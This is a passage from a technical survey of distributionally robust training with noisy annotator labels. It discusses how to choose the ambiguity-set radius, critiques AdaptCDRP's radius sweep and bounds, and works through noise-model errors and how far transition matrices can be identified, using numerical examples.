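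with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term bounds the average error in the class shares, and the second allows for an unlucky sample. With three classes and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.19 for 100 photographs and 0.019 for 10,000.

This calculation covers only sampling error. Suppose the trainer instead computes a true-label posterior from recorded labels, and believes that annotators record 20% of vans as cars when the true rate is 30%. Half the vehicles are cars, and annotators record 10% of the cars as vans. The trainer's probability of a car is then 0.82 when it should be 0.75 for a photograph recorded as "car", and 0.11 when it should be 0.125 for one recorded as "van". To cover this error, $\varrho$ must be at least 0.068 with separate balls and about 0.046 with a shared budget, however many more noisy labels the trainer collects.

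Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this remainder a robustness floor and propose a way to remove it. They compare a model's predicted distributions with held-out outcomes, and use the differences to shift the centre of the ball and change the transport costs. In their theory, the required radius shrinks to zero as the estimated correction becomes more accurate. But the held-out outcomes have to be true ones, because a correction based on recorded labels would fit the model to the annotators' errors. The correction formula also relies on numerical outcomes, which a model can predict too high or too low, so it does not suit unordered classes such as cars, vans and trucks.

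A more general weakness of coverage is that a confidence level chosen without regard to the data or the loss has no particular connection with good performance, as Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) argue in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

A less demanding rule requires only that the worst-case risk be at least as high as the true risk, with high probability. For the poor photograph, the reference is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for car, van and truck, and the prediction is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). If the true distribution is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), coverage requires $\varrho=0.1$, but the less demanding rule holds at a radius of zero because the true risk of 0.67 is below the nominal risk of 0.84. If the true distribution is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), both rules require a radius of 0.1. The less demanding rule has two disadvantages. The radius it gives depends on the prediction, which changes during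 training, and checking the rule requires the true risk.

### Covering the best classifier instead of the distribution

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy's robust Wasserstein profile inference needs a smaller ball for a different reason. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that minimise the true risk. The ball must contain some distribution under which $\theta^*$ is the best fit, but that distribution need not be the true one. The distance to the nearest such distribution is the profile function,

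$$R_n(\theta^*)=\min_Q\Bigl\{d(Q,\hat P_n):\;\mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(X),Y)\bigr]=0\Bigr\},$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the training sample. The condition that the average gradient is zero identifies the distributions that $\theta^*$ fits best. The rule sets the radius at a high percentile of $R_n(\theta^*)$, such as the 95th, over repeated samples.

For example, suppose a dataset has 100 kinds of photograph, with 100 correctly labelled examples of each, and the true share of cars is one half in every kind. The classifier must give every photograph the same probability of "car", so the best choice is 0.5. With inputs fixed and a shared budget, coverage requires $\varrho\approx0.045$, because the observed share of cars typically differs from one half by about 0.04 within a kind. Profile inference requires a radius of only about 0.01, because it only has to bring the overall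 share to one half, and the errors mostly cancel across kinds. The difference between the two radii can be larger when the ball also covers inputs with many dimensions, because the coverage radius then shrinks very slowly as data accumulate.

The rule does not help with biased labels, because it protects the best classifier for the distribution that produced the data. Annotators with the error rates above would record 60% of these vehicles as cars, when the true share is 50%. With 10,000 labels, the radius would still be about 0.01, which is a tenth of the 0.1 gap between the two shares. The method also relies on a well-defined best parameter. Large networks don't have one, because many settings of their weights give the same predictions.

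### Using a measured error rate

An audit can measure errors that more noisy data would not reveal. The distribution of photographs with their recorded labels differs from the distribution with their true labels only where a recorded label is wrong, so the total variation distance between the two is at most the noise rate $r$. In 2020, Wang and colleagues used this kind of bound for a fairness problem in which the records of people's protected groups contained errors. They required the fairness conditions to hold for every distribution within the bound.

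Suppose an expert relabels 500 randomly chosen photographs and finds 100 errors. The estimated noise rate is 20%, and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 23%, so a shared budget of $\varrho=0.23$ would be large enough. The trainer doesn't need a transition matrix, and the estimate includes systematic errors such as those on vans at dusk.

A ball this large around the raw labels gives only the weak guarantee described earlier. Auditing the reference distribution that training will use makes more sense. If the expert finds 20 of 500 pseudo-labels wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 6%, but the guarantee then covers only the kinds of photograph that receive pseudo-labels.

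The expert can audit a soft posterior by checking whole groups of examples. Comparing it with one true label at a time would make even a perfect posterior look wrong. If 75% of a group of photographs show cars, the correct posterior of (0.75, 0.25) is on average 0.375 away from the individual labels. In a group check, if the posterior gives "car" a probability of 0.82 and only 75% of the audited photographs show cars, the average error is at least 0.07. It could be larger, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a group.

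The same 500 clean labels could also improve the estimated transition matrix, which would change the reference distribution. That may be a better use for them, since a larger radius cannot make the reference distribution favour the correct class. The radius formula of Birrell and Ebrahimi also starts from a noise rate, but it applies to best-case training with a different distance.

### Trading average loss against sensitivity

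Gotoh and colleagues prefer to treat robustness as a second objective. They measure it by the worst-case sensitivity, which robust training penalises when the radius is small. They recommend plotting this sensitivity against the nominal loss for a range of radii and choosing a point on the curve.

For a total variation ball around one photograph's label distribution, the sensitivity is the difference between the highest and lowest losses. (The table in the 2020 paper by Gotoh and colleagues gives half this difference, because their distance does not halve the sum of absolute differences.) For the poor photograph and cross-entropy, the best robust predictions give this curve:

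| $\varrho$ | Prediction for car, van and truck | Nominal loss | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.80 | 1.95 |
| 0.05 | (0.65, 0.20, 0.15) | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The first step, to $\varrho=0.05$, reduces the sensitivity by a quarter and raises the nominal loss by 1.4%. The last step reduces the sensitivity by less and raises the loss by almost nine times as much. At every point on the curve, $\varrho$ is the rate at which the nominal loss rises as sensitivity falls, so a trainer who chooses 0.1 accepts up to 0.1 of extra loss for each unit of sensitivity removed. The curve shows this tradeoff, but the trainer still has to decide whether the lower sensitivity is worth the extra loss.

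For noisy labels, the main problem is that both quantities depend on the reference distribution. If the photograph shows a van, the table stays the same. A shared budget adds another difficulty, because the sensitivity is then the largest loss gap in the data set, which a single very confident prediction can determine.

The argument for this rule is stronger when the alternative is to choose the radius with the lowest estimated average loss. Gotoh and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held out from training, can select a radius of zero even when the model is very uncertain. Cross-validation measures performance on data like the training data, so it doesn't measure how well a radius protects against a change in the distribution.

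### Recent methods for calibrating the radius

Several methods from 2026 calibrate the ambiguity set on data instead of using a theoretical formula. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, try to avoid exaggerating rare disasters when planning power systems. In one of their examples, a Wasserstein worst case raises the probability of an extreme event from 1% to 8.5%. Adding a Kullback-Leibler penalty to the distance limits the increase to 4.8%. They choose the radius of the combined set by bootstrap resampling so that its confidence level matches that of an ordinary Wasserstein ball.

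A ball over labels has the same tendency. At $\varrho=0.1$, the worst case can raise a class's probability from 0.01 to 0.11. A Kullback-Leibler penalty could limit this around a soft posterior, but around a hard pseudo-label it would prevent any change. Bootstrapping noisy labels does not correct bias either. If annotators label most vans at dusk as cars, almost every resampled data set will repeat the error, and the bootstrap will treat it as certain.

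Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the possible outcomes into regions and give each its own transport budget. They choose the budgets so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution at a prescribed rate across a given class of distributions. Regional budgets could help with label noise. In the earlier example where the posterior was wrong only at dusk, a shared budget of 0.03 was enough, but the adversary could use it on other photographs. With two regions, the whole budget could go to the dusk photographs, but someone would have to know that the posterior was wrong at dusk.

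A learned radius might find such regions automatically. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026, not the Guo who wrote AdaptCDRP) trained a network to predict a separate radius for each day of a stock portfolio, with the 90th percentile of the forecast error as the target. The radii covered the actual error on only 75.5% of test days, because training also rewarded small radii and good investment decisions. Without the calibration term, coverage fell to zero and the annualised return fell from 26% to −11%.

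No one has yet shown that these four methods work with label noise. Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on synthetic problems and power outages, Papagoudis and Boskos tested theirs on simulated decision problems, and the other two were applied to power planning and share prices. All four calibrate against outcomes the user can eventually observe or distributions the user specifies, but someone training on noisy labels never observes the true class.

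### Validating with noisy labels

In practice, the usual way to choose a setting is to train with several values and compare the results on a validation set. If the validation labels are noisy too, the comparison can still work. Under symmetric noise with rate $\tau$, a classifier with true accuracy $a$ has an expected accuracy on noisy labels of

$$a(1-\tau)+(1-a)\frac{\tau}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, this is $0.044+0.556a$. True accuracies of 85% and 80% appear as about 51.7% and 48.9%. The better classifier still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.8.

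A smaller lead is harder to detect. If each classifier has a separate validation sample of 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about one point. A lead of 2.8 points would usually be detectable, but a true lead of one point would shrink to about 0.56, and chance could easily reverse it. Distinguishing the 85% classifier from the 80% one as reliably as with clean labels would take five to six times as many noisy labels. Testing both classifiers on the same images helps, because some of the chance variation cancels.

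Accuracy is a safer criterion here than cross-entropy. Suppose the reference distribution puts every photograph at its true class, and each photograph has its own ball. Robust training then gives the true class a probability of $1-\varrho$ and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. Cross-entropy on noisy validation labels is lowest when the predictions match the noisy label probabilities, which are 0.6 for the true class and 0.044 for each of the others. Validation would therefore select $\varrho=0.4$, the noise rate, although the best radius for clean labels is zero. Passing the predictions through the correct transition matrix before scoring them, as forward correction does, would avoid this.

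Validation accuracy also misses some effects of the radius. No radius overturns the reference's preferred class for a single photograph, so the radius can affect accuracy only by changing what the network learns across many examples.

Class-conditional noise can make the less accurate of two classifiers score higher on noisy labels. The annotators in the earlier example mislabel 10% of cars and 30% of vans, with equal numbers of each, so a perfect classifier would match 80% of their labels. Misclassifying a car lowers the chance of a match from 0.9 to 0.1, but misclassifying a van lowers it only from 0.7 to 0.3. If one classifier gets 8% of all the photographs wrong, all of them cars, and another gets 12% wrong, all of them vans, their true accuracies are 92% and 88%, but their scores on the noisy labels are 73.6% and 75.2%.

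Instance-dependent noise can cause larger reversals, because a classifier can learn the annotators' mistakes and score higher for repeating them. Suppose 5% of the photographs show vans at dusk, annotators label 80% of these as cars, and every other label is correct. A classifier that calls every dusk van a car and makes no other mistakes has a true accuracy of 95%. Another gets the dusk vans right but misclassifies other photographs, amounting to 3% of the total, so its true accuracy is 97%. On noisy validation labels, the first scores 99% and the second 93%. A larger validation set would only make the wrong choice more certain. Validation on these labels would probably rule out any radius that stopped the network from learning the dusk pattern.

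### What crowd-hpo found

*crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods for learning from several annotators on 35 data sets with real human labels, and tuned each method's settings using only noisy validation labels. Some of its selection criteria compare the classifier's predictions with a combined label, such as a majority vote. Others predict the label each annotator would give and compare it with the label that annotator gave.

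Herde and colleagues' main finding is that such criteria are effective for choosing settings. This is encouraging because the labels came from people rather than from a simulation with convenient noise. However, the finding concerns average performance over many methods and data sets, so it does not rule out failures of the kind described above. They also review earlier work in which localised, systematic label errors misled ordinary validation. One remedy from that work is to add artificial noise to the training labels but not to the validation labels, which penalises models that fit spurious patterns.

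They also show that tuning can change how methods rank. On a set of news articles, crowd-layer came first with default settings but fifth after tuning with clean validation labels, while another method rose from ninth to first. Comparing a robust method with a tuned radius to rivals with default settings could therefore be misleading.

To select a model for AdaptCDRP, Guo and colleagues held out 10% of the training data, with its noisy labels, as a validation set on every data set except LabelMe. Their appendix says they chose the model with the lowest validation accuracy, which is presumably a slip. Herde and colleagues note that Guo's group did not analyse how label noise affected the selection.

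### The radius sweep in AdaptCDRP

Guo and colleagues also tried different values of the radius $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and between 0 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. They simulated five annotators whose errors depended on the image, in groups with average error rates of about 20%, 35% and 50%, and kept one label for each image. Test accuracy was relatively low when $\varepsilon$ was near zero and fell again when $\varepsilon$ became large.

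This supports using an intermediate radius with their algorithm but gives no rule for finding one. The curves use clean test labels, which a trainer would not have. They are also hard to transfer to another problem, because the description of the experimental set-up gives neither $\kappa$ nor $p$. If both are 1, the largest radii allow the worst case to move 10% of the label probability on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

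They justify the two ranges by stating that $\varepsilon$ should lie between 0 and $1/K$, and refer to the proof of their formula for the worst-case risk. The proof does not establish this limit. It uses the sorted list of label terms described earlier and distinguishes these cases:

| Budget | Best multiplier |
|---|---|
| $\varrho\le \hat P_{(1)}/n$ | Set by the first term in the list |
| Between the two limits | Set by the term where the budget runs out |
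| $\varrho\ge \frac1n\sum_t \hat P_{(t)}$ | Zero |

Here $\hat P_{(t)}$ is the reference probability of the $t$-th term. The posterior probabilities for each photograph sum to 1, so their sum over all $n$ photographs, divided by $n$, is also 1. The upper limit is therefore $\varrho=1$, where the adversary can move all the probability. The value $1/K$ has no special significance, and the comparison involves $\varrho$, which equals $\varepsilon$ only for particular choices of $\kappa$ and $p$. Around a hard label with ten classes, the ball contains the uniform distribution only once $\varrho$ reaches 0.9. The range may be sensible to search, but larger values are also mathematically valid.

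Clipping makes the sweep harder to interpret. With predicted probabilities limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, no label can have a loss above 4.6. When a network is confident about one of ten classes, the least likely class usually has a probability below 0.01. If the adversary moves a label there, small changes to the prediction do not change the loss. For a hard label, the clipped worst-case loss is therefore lowest when the network is nearly certain of that label, for every $\varrho$ up to about 0.2, whereas without clipping it would be lowest when the network gives the label a probability of $1-\varrho$.

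With 100 classes, at least one class always has a probability of 0.01 or less, so the highest clipped loss is 4.6 whatever the network predicts. The adversary can stop training from making the network's most confident predictions more confident, but it cannot make them less confident. If $\varrho$ was at most 0.01 on CIFAR-100, this would affect only about 1% of the examples at a time, and those already have very small gradients. Such a weak effect seems unlikely to explain a noticeable change in accuracy. Part of the explanation may be a small $\kappa$, which would make $\varrho$ larger, or the way the algorithm updates the multiplier.

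### How the multiplier follows the radius

AdaptCDRP adjusts $\gamma$ automatically, which can give the impression that it also chooses how robust to be. After each update of a network, the algorithm finds the value $\gamma_0$ at which the sorted list exhausts the budget. It then makes one correction. If $s$ is the share of labels that the worst case changes at the current multiplier, the correction is

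$$\gamma=\gamma_0-\frac{1}{\lambda}\bigl(\varepsilon^p-\kappa^p s\bigr)=\gamma_0-\frac{\kappa^p}{\lambda}(\varrho-s),$$

where $\lambda$ controls the size of the step. If the worst case changes more labels than the budget allows, the multiplier rises and makes further changes more expensive. If it changes fewer, the multiplier falls. For example, let $\kappa=p=\lambda=1$, $\varrho=0.1$ and $\gamma_0=2.77$. If the worst case is changing 15% of the labels, the new multiplier is 2.82.

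The update finds the Lagrange multiplier that matches a given radius, but it does not show which radius is better. Doubling $\varepsilon$ lowers the multiplier and makes the adversary stronger. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to minimize the training loss would not work, because a larger ball can only raise the worst-case risk, so the minimum is always at $\varepsilon=0$.

### Why the generalisation bound does not choose it either

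Guo and colleagues also prove a bound that contains $\varepsilon$. For a fixed classifier and reference distribution, the worst-case risk in the relaxed problem differs from its estimate on $n$ training examples by at most

$$\frac{C_1L\kappa^p}{\varepsilon^{p-1}\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. Here $M$ is the highest possible loss, $L\kappa$ bounds the difference between the losses on two labels, and $C_1$ is a constant, which their proof shows can be 15.

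For $p=1$, the bound does not depend on the radius. With 45,000 training images, clipped cross-entropy and 95% confidence, it is about 0.35 whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 or 0.1. For $p=2$, the first term falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, so using the bound to choose the radius would always favour a larger one. This dependence on $\varepsilon$ is an artefact of the proof. With a flat flip cost, the relaxed problem is the same for every $p$ once $\varrho$ is fixed, so the bound for $p=1$ applies to every $p$.

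The bound is also unsuited to choosing a radius because it measures only how accurately a sample estimates the worst-case risk. Choosing a radius requires comparing the worst-case risk with the true risk, which depends on the error in the reference distribution, and the formula omits that error. The assumption of a fixed reference distribution also does not hold exactly in AdaptCDRP, because the pseudo-labels come from the same training data.

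## How the method depends on the assumed noise model

Much of the error that the radius has to cover comes from the noise model, which describes how annotators make mistakes. A small error in this model can put the reference distribution far from the true one, especially when the labels are very noisy.

### How noise enlarges an error

Take two classes. Let $e_0$ be the share of vans that annotators record as cars and $e_1$ the share of cars that they record as vans, whatever the photograph looks like. Write $q$ for the probability that a photograph shows a car and $\tilde q$ for the probability that its recorded label is "car". Such a label comes either from a correctly labelled car or from a mislabelled van, so the straight-line relation given earlier for one pair of rates has the general form

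$$\tilde q=(1-e_1)\,q+e_0\,(1-q)=e_0+(1-e_0-e_1)\,q.$$

Novello and Tonello prove that a network trained on unlimited noisy labels learns this straight line instead of $q$. To get back to the true probability, the trainer has to solve for it:

$$q=\frac{\tilde q-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

The division matters for the radius. An error in $\tilde q$, from a small sample or a poorly fitted network, grows by a factor of $1/(1-e_0-e_1)$ on its way to $q$. With the same error rate for both classes, the factors are:

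| Noise rate | Slope | Enlargement factor | Radius $\varrho$ to cover an error of 0.03 in $\tilde q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 5 | 0.15 |

At 50% the slope is zero and the recorded labels contain no information about the true ones.

With more classes, the factor depends on which classes are involved. For the three-vehicle transition matrix in the first section, a small shift of recorded labels from "car" to "truck" corresponds to a true shift 1.7 times as large. The factor is 2.5 for a shift from "car" to "van", which annotators confuse more often. Farokhi proves in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* that a finite factor exists whenever the smallest diagonal entry of the matrix is more than $K$ times the largest off-diagonal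 entry. The three-vehicle matrix has finite factors but just fails this condition, because 0.6 is not more than three times 0.2. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary, as Farokhi suspects.

### When the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose annotators label similar photographs "car" 70% of the time, and the trainer knows this figure exactly. If the noise rate is 20% for both classes, the true probability of a car is $(0.7-0.2)/0.6=0.83$. If the rate is 30%, it is $(0.7-0.3)/0.4=1$. In this example, a ten-point error in the assumed noise rate changes the estimated probability of a car by 17 points.

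The reference distribution of Guo and colleagues also uses each photograph's recorded label, so the assumed rate enters a second time through Bayes's rule:

| Probability of a car | Assuming 20% noise | Assuming 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the label | 0.83 | 1 |
| Recorded as "car" | 0.95 | 1 |
| Recorded as "van" | 0.56 | 1 |

If the true rate is 30%, a trainer who assumes 20% needs $\varrho=0.44$ with separate balls, because of the photographs recorded as "van". With a shared budget, the trainer needs only 0.17, because those photographs make up 30% of the total and the error on the others is small.

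The two sources of error combine simply. Let $a$ be the error in the estimate of $\tilde q$, let $b$ be the larger of the errors in the two assumed rates, and write hats for estimated quantities. Then

$$|\hat q-q|\;\le\;\frac{a+b}{1-\hat e_0-\hat e_1}.$$

Hanada and Futami's bound on estimated calibration error includes the same term for wrong noise rates. With $a=0.02$ and $b=0.05$, the limit is 0.12 at an assumed noise rate of 20% and 0.35 at 40%. A separate ball of radius 0.35 reduces every two-class reference whose larger probability is below 0.85 to an even split. At 40% noise, a five-point uncertainty about the annotators is therefore enough to make most of the labels useless.

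The data can show that the assumed noise rate is too high. If the true rate is 20% and the trainer assumes 30%, the clearest cars have $\tilde q=0.8$ and the formula returns an impossible probability of 1.25. An assumed rate that is too low is harder to notice, because the formula returns no impossible values and clear photographs look ambiguous.

The trainer also needs the noise rate for each class, not just the overall rate. In the running example, annotators record 30% of vans as cars and 10% of cars as vans. With equal numbers of each, that is 20% noise overall. A trainer who assumes 20% for both classes would assign a photograph with $\tilde q=0.55$ a 0.58 probability of being a car, when the correct value is 0.42. The error is again 0.17, but this time the reference gives the wrong class the higher probability, and no choice of radius can reverse that.

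### Annotators who copy one another

Methods that combine labels from several annotators usually assume that the annotators err independently, given the true label. Purificato and colleagues, for example, model the number of correct votes as binomial. Under this model, if five annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 5.8% of the time. If all five copy the same person, the error rate is 20%.

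The effect on the posterior is larger when annotators agree. Suppose cars and vans are equally common and all five say "car". Under independence, the probability of a car is

$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.8^5+0.2^5}\approx0.999.$$

If four of them copied the fifth, there is really only one label, and the probability is 0.8. Occasional copying matters too. Here the annotators all copy one person on a random share of the photographs and otherwise work alone:

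| Share of photographs copied | Probability of a car when all five say "car" | $\varrho$ needed around 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.993 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.849 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Adding more annotators who copy raises the probability that the reference distribution gives the shared label, but the true probability stays at 0.8. Filtering on the posterior doesn't help either, because AdaptCDRP would compute odds of 1,024 to one and keep the photographs at any sensible threshold. If the annotators always copied, a fifth of the pseudo-labels would be wrong.

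Estimating annotators' accuracy from their agreement makes the problem worse. If five annotators always copy one another, a model that assumes independent errors fits their labels best by estimating that none of them ever makes a mistake.

One experiment suggests independence can still be a usable approximation. Hanada and Futami grouped the human labels of CIFAR-10N into animals and vehicles and adjusted a classifier's probabilities using three labels per image. Matching the average human label cut the apparent calibration error from 2.8 to 0.5 percentage points, but made the probabilities worse when judged against the original CIFAR-10 labels. Correcting for estimated error rates, under the independence assumption, improved them. But people seldom mistake an animal for a vehicle, so this was probably an easy test.

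### Placing the ball around the noisy data

Guo and colleagues apply the noise model first and then draw a ball around the result. Hsieh and Gan, in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, reverse the order. Let $N(P)$ be the distribution of recorded data that a true distribution $P$ would produce after the noise, and let $\tilde P_n$ be the distribution of the $n$ noisy examples. Their ambiguity set is

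$$\bigl\{P:\;d\bigl(N(P),\,\tilde P_n\bigr)\le\varepsilon\bigr\}.$$

This set is the inverse image of the ball around the noisy data. Hsieh and Gan use the Wasserstein distance and continuous quantities with added noise. Farokhi had earlier built the same kind of set with total variation and a finite list of outcomes, a setting that is closer to class labels.

For two classes, the inverse image of a total variation ball is an interval around the corrected share of cars, with half-width $\varepsilon/(1-e_0-e_1)$. With three or more classes, it is generally not a ball. Under the three-vehicle matrix, it extends further between "car" and "van" than between "car" and "truck", so the adversary has more freedom where annotators' confusions leave more doubt about the true class. Using the same flip cost for every pair of classes around the posterior cannot capture this difference.

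The main advantage is that the radius only has to cover sampling error in the noisy data, so it shrinks as the data grow. Farokhi uses the radius

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\max\{K,\;2\ln(2/\alpha)\}}{n}}$$

for a confidence level of $1-\alpha$. Suppose half the vehicles are cars and the annotators in the running example record exactly 60% as cars. A ball placed directly around the recorded share would always need a radius of at least 0.1, but the inverse image needs no such allowance if the noise model is right. The last column shows what happens if the trainer believes that annotators mislabel 20% of vans instead of 30%:

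| Noisy labels | Plausible shares of cars, correct rates | Plausible shares of cars, wrong rate for vans |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% to 64% | 45% to 69% |
| 10,000 | 45% to 55% | 53% to 61% |
| 100,000 | 49% to 51% | 56% to 58% |

With 1,000 labels, the wrong model's interval is still wide enough to contain the true share of 50%, but with 10,000 it isn't, and more data only narrow it further around the wrong value. By contrast, the radius of a ball on the true-label posterior is meant to cover errors in the noise model, so it cannot safely shrink to zero as noisy labels accumulate.

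A trainer could combine the two by including every distribution that is plausible under at least one believable noise rate. With 10,000 labels and a noise rate for vans between 20% and 30%, the share of cars would range from 45% to 61%.

Hsieh and Gan prove that their set gives a less pessimistic worst case than a ball of the same radius around the noisy data, provided the noise leaves the average unchanged. Label errors do change the average. If a van counts as 0 and a car as 1, an error can only raise a van's recorded value, so the average for vans is 0.3 when 30% of them are recorded as cars. Hsieh and Gan also cover biased noise, and acknowledge that their set can then be the more conservative one. With two classes, it is wider than the direct ball at the same radius by the enlargement factor, but it can use a smaller radius, which is its advantage for labels.

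Both papers assume a known noise process, which is realistic when someone adds the noise on purpose. Farokhi tested the method on loan records after adding random noise of a published kind to protect privacy. As the number of records grew, the error of the robust regression approached that of a model fitted to the original data. A company that randomly flips survey answers for privacy could also use the method, but the error rates of human annotators are not published.

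### What class-conditional noise leaves undetermined

Noisy data generally can't determine the noise rates, however much there is, even when the noise is class-conditional. Suppose $\tilde q$ runs from 0.2 for the clearest vans to 0.8 for the clearest cars. Annotators may mislabel 20% of each class, in which case the clearest photographs show their class with certainty. Or they may make no mistakes, in which case even the clearest photographs are ambiguous. The recorded labels have the same distribution under both explanations.

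Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, give a general version of this argument. They mix a little of one class's distribution into the other's and adjust the noise rates so that the observed data stay unchanged.

The noisy labels still limit the noise rates. In the example, neither $e_0$ nor $e_1$ can exceed 0.2, because every $\tilde q$ must lie between $e_0$ and $1-e_1$. For a photograph with $\tilde q=0.7$, the allowed pairs of rates give true probabilities from 0.625 to 0.875. A reference of 0.75 with $\varrho=0.125$ would cover that range. This is a defensible way to choose a radius, though collecting more noisy labels would not reduce that radius.

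Narrowing the range requires an extra assumption, usually that each class has anchor points, inputs that certainly belong to it. This assumption selects the highest noise rates in the range, here 20% for both classes. If the clearest photographs are only 98% certain to belong to their class, the assumption stretches true probabilities between 0.02 and 0.98 to span 0 to 1, an error of at most about 0.02 at any noise rate. If they are only 80% certain, a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.83.

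de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, weaken the assumption. For each class, they search for a group of inputs that annotators almost always record as that class, and require the group to contain at least a share $\gamma$ of the data. The recorded labels within the group then estimate the error rates for the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no estimated rate for the class is off by more than

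$$\frac{2}{\text{margin}}\,\bigl(\text{impurity}+\text{search error}\bigr)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The impurity is the smallest share of other classes that any group of the required size can have. The search error measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best group for the recorded labels. The group has $m$ examples. The margin is the chance that annotators record the class correctly, minus the highest chance that they record another class as this one. For two classes, the margin equals the slope, so the multiplier $2/\text{margin}$ is 3.3 at 20% noise and 10 at 40%. A smaller group can be purer but has a larger sampling error. If no pure group exists, some bias remains however much data is used.

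Averaging over a group avoids a serious weakness of the older method, which relies on a network's prediction at a single input. In a standard theoretical setting with ten input dimensions and moderate smoothness, halving the error of a single-input prediction can take 4,096 times as many examples, while halving the sampling error of a group average takes four times as many.

Zhang, Tian and Li show that the transition matrix can be identified without anchor points. They assume that the log-odds between true classes are a linear function of some known features, as in logistic regression, and that no feature is a linear combination of the others. Intuitively, a logistic curve should approach certainty as its score grows, so if the recorded labels level off at 80%, the missing 20% must be noise. This inference can fail if the assumed curve is wrong, since real ambiguity could produce the same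 plateau.

Extra annotators can replace assumptions about the inputs. Hanada and Futami explain that three are enough for two classes if they err independently and none of them guesses at random. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) divides the annotators into three blocks and treats the labels from each block as one measurement. The underlying theorem requires independence only between blocks, so annotators within a block may copy one another, but the trainer has to know who copies whom to form the blocks. Either way, the labels determine the error rates only up to swapping the names of the classes, so the trainer must also assume, for instance, that a given annotator is right more often than wrong.

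### What instance-dependent noise leaves undetermined

Class-conditional noise has $K^2$ unknown constants. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that instance-dependent noise has $K^2$ unknown functions of the input. With two classes, each photograph supplies one equation,

$$\tilde q(x)=e_0(x)+\bigl(1-e_0(x)-e_1(x)\bigr)\,q(x),$$

with three unknowns, and nothing connects one photograph to the next. If $\tilde q(x)=0.7$, the photograph could certainly show a car that annotators mislabel 30% of the time, or certainly show a van that they mislabel 70% of the time.

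Requiring both error rates to stay below one half still does not settle the class of an ambiguous photograph. With $e_0=0.45$ and $e_1=0$, a $\tilde q$ of 0.7 implies a true probability of only 0.45. A lower cap does more. If neither rate exceeds $c$ at any photograph, and $\tilde q$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$, the true probability lies between $(\tilde q-c)/(1-c)$ and $\tilde q/(1-c)$. A ball around the midpoint covers this range when

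$$\varrho=\frac{c}{2(1-c)},$$

which is 0.06 for a cap of 10%, 0.125 for 20% and 0.33 for 40%. The cap turns a vague belief about annotators into a radius for the class probability, without a full noise model. But it has to hold for the hardest photographs, so an average noise rate is no substitute.

*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists a bounded noise rate among the assumptions made in earlier work. Its own approach assumes that the true class and other hidden features generate each input, so the inputs contain some information about the class. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar inputs have similar transition matrices. Their method beat earlier ones on four synthetic and two real data sets. In theory, though, this assumption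 cannot be enough to identify the matrices, because even a single matrix shared by all inputs, the smoothest possible case, is not identifiable without further assumptions.

*MIND* (2026) models the noise matrix at each input as a weighted mixture of a few basic matrices, one for each hidden type of error. One type could cover photographs taken at dusk and another those taken in daylight. Its identifiability theorem requires each basic matrix to be diagonally dominant, which means roughly that correct labels outweigh wrong ones. If annotators label 80% of vans photographed at dusk as cars, the dusk matrix violates this condition, so the theorem does not cover the most harmful errors.

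There is still a practical argument for using a single matrix. de Juan and colleagues note that class-conditional methods have worked well even where the noise may vary between inputs. The matrix's few constants are much easier to estimate than a function of the input, and the radius can cover some of the remaining error.

### Right on average, wrong for particular people

Even a perfect noise model describes only how often labels are wrong, so a doctor cannot use it to identify which patients in a data set have the wrong label. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects the people a model is used on. It compares the mistakes a model appears to make, judged by the noisy labels, with those it really makes. A prediction is "regretful" when the two disagree, either because an apparently correct prediction is wrong or because an apparent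 mistake is correct.

The expected share of regretful predictions provably equals the probability that a label is wrong, given the input and its recorded label. For a model trained without any correction, this follows almost immediately from the definition. With two classes, a wrong label always makes a correct prediction look incorrect and an incorrect one look correct, so a better classifier cannot reduce regret.

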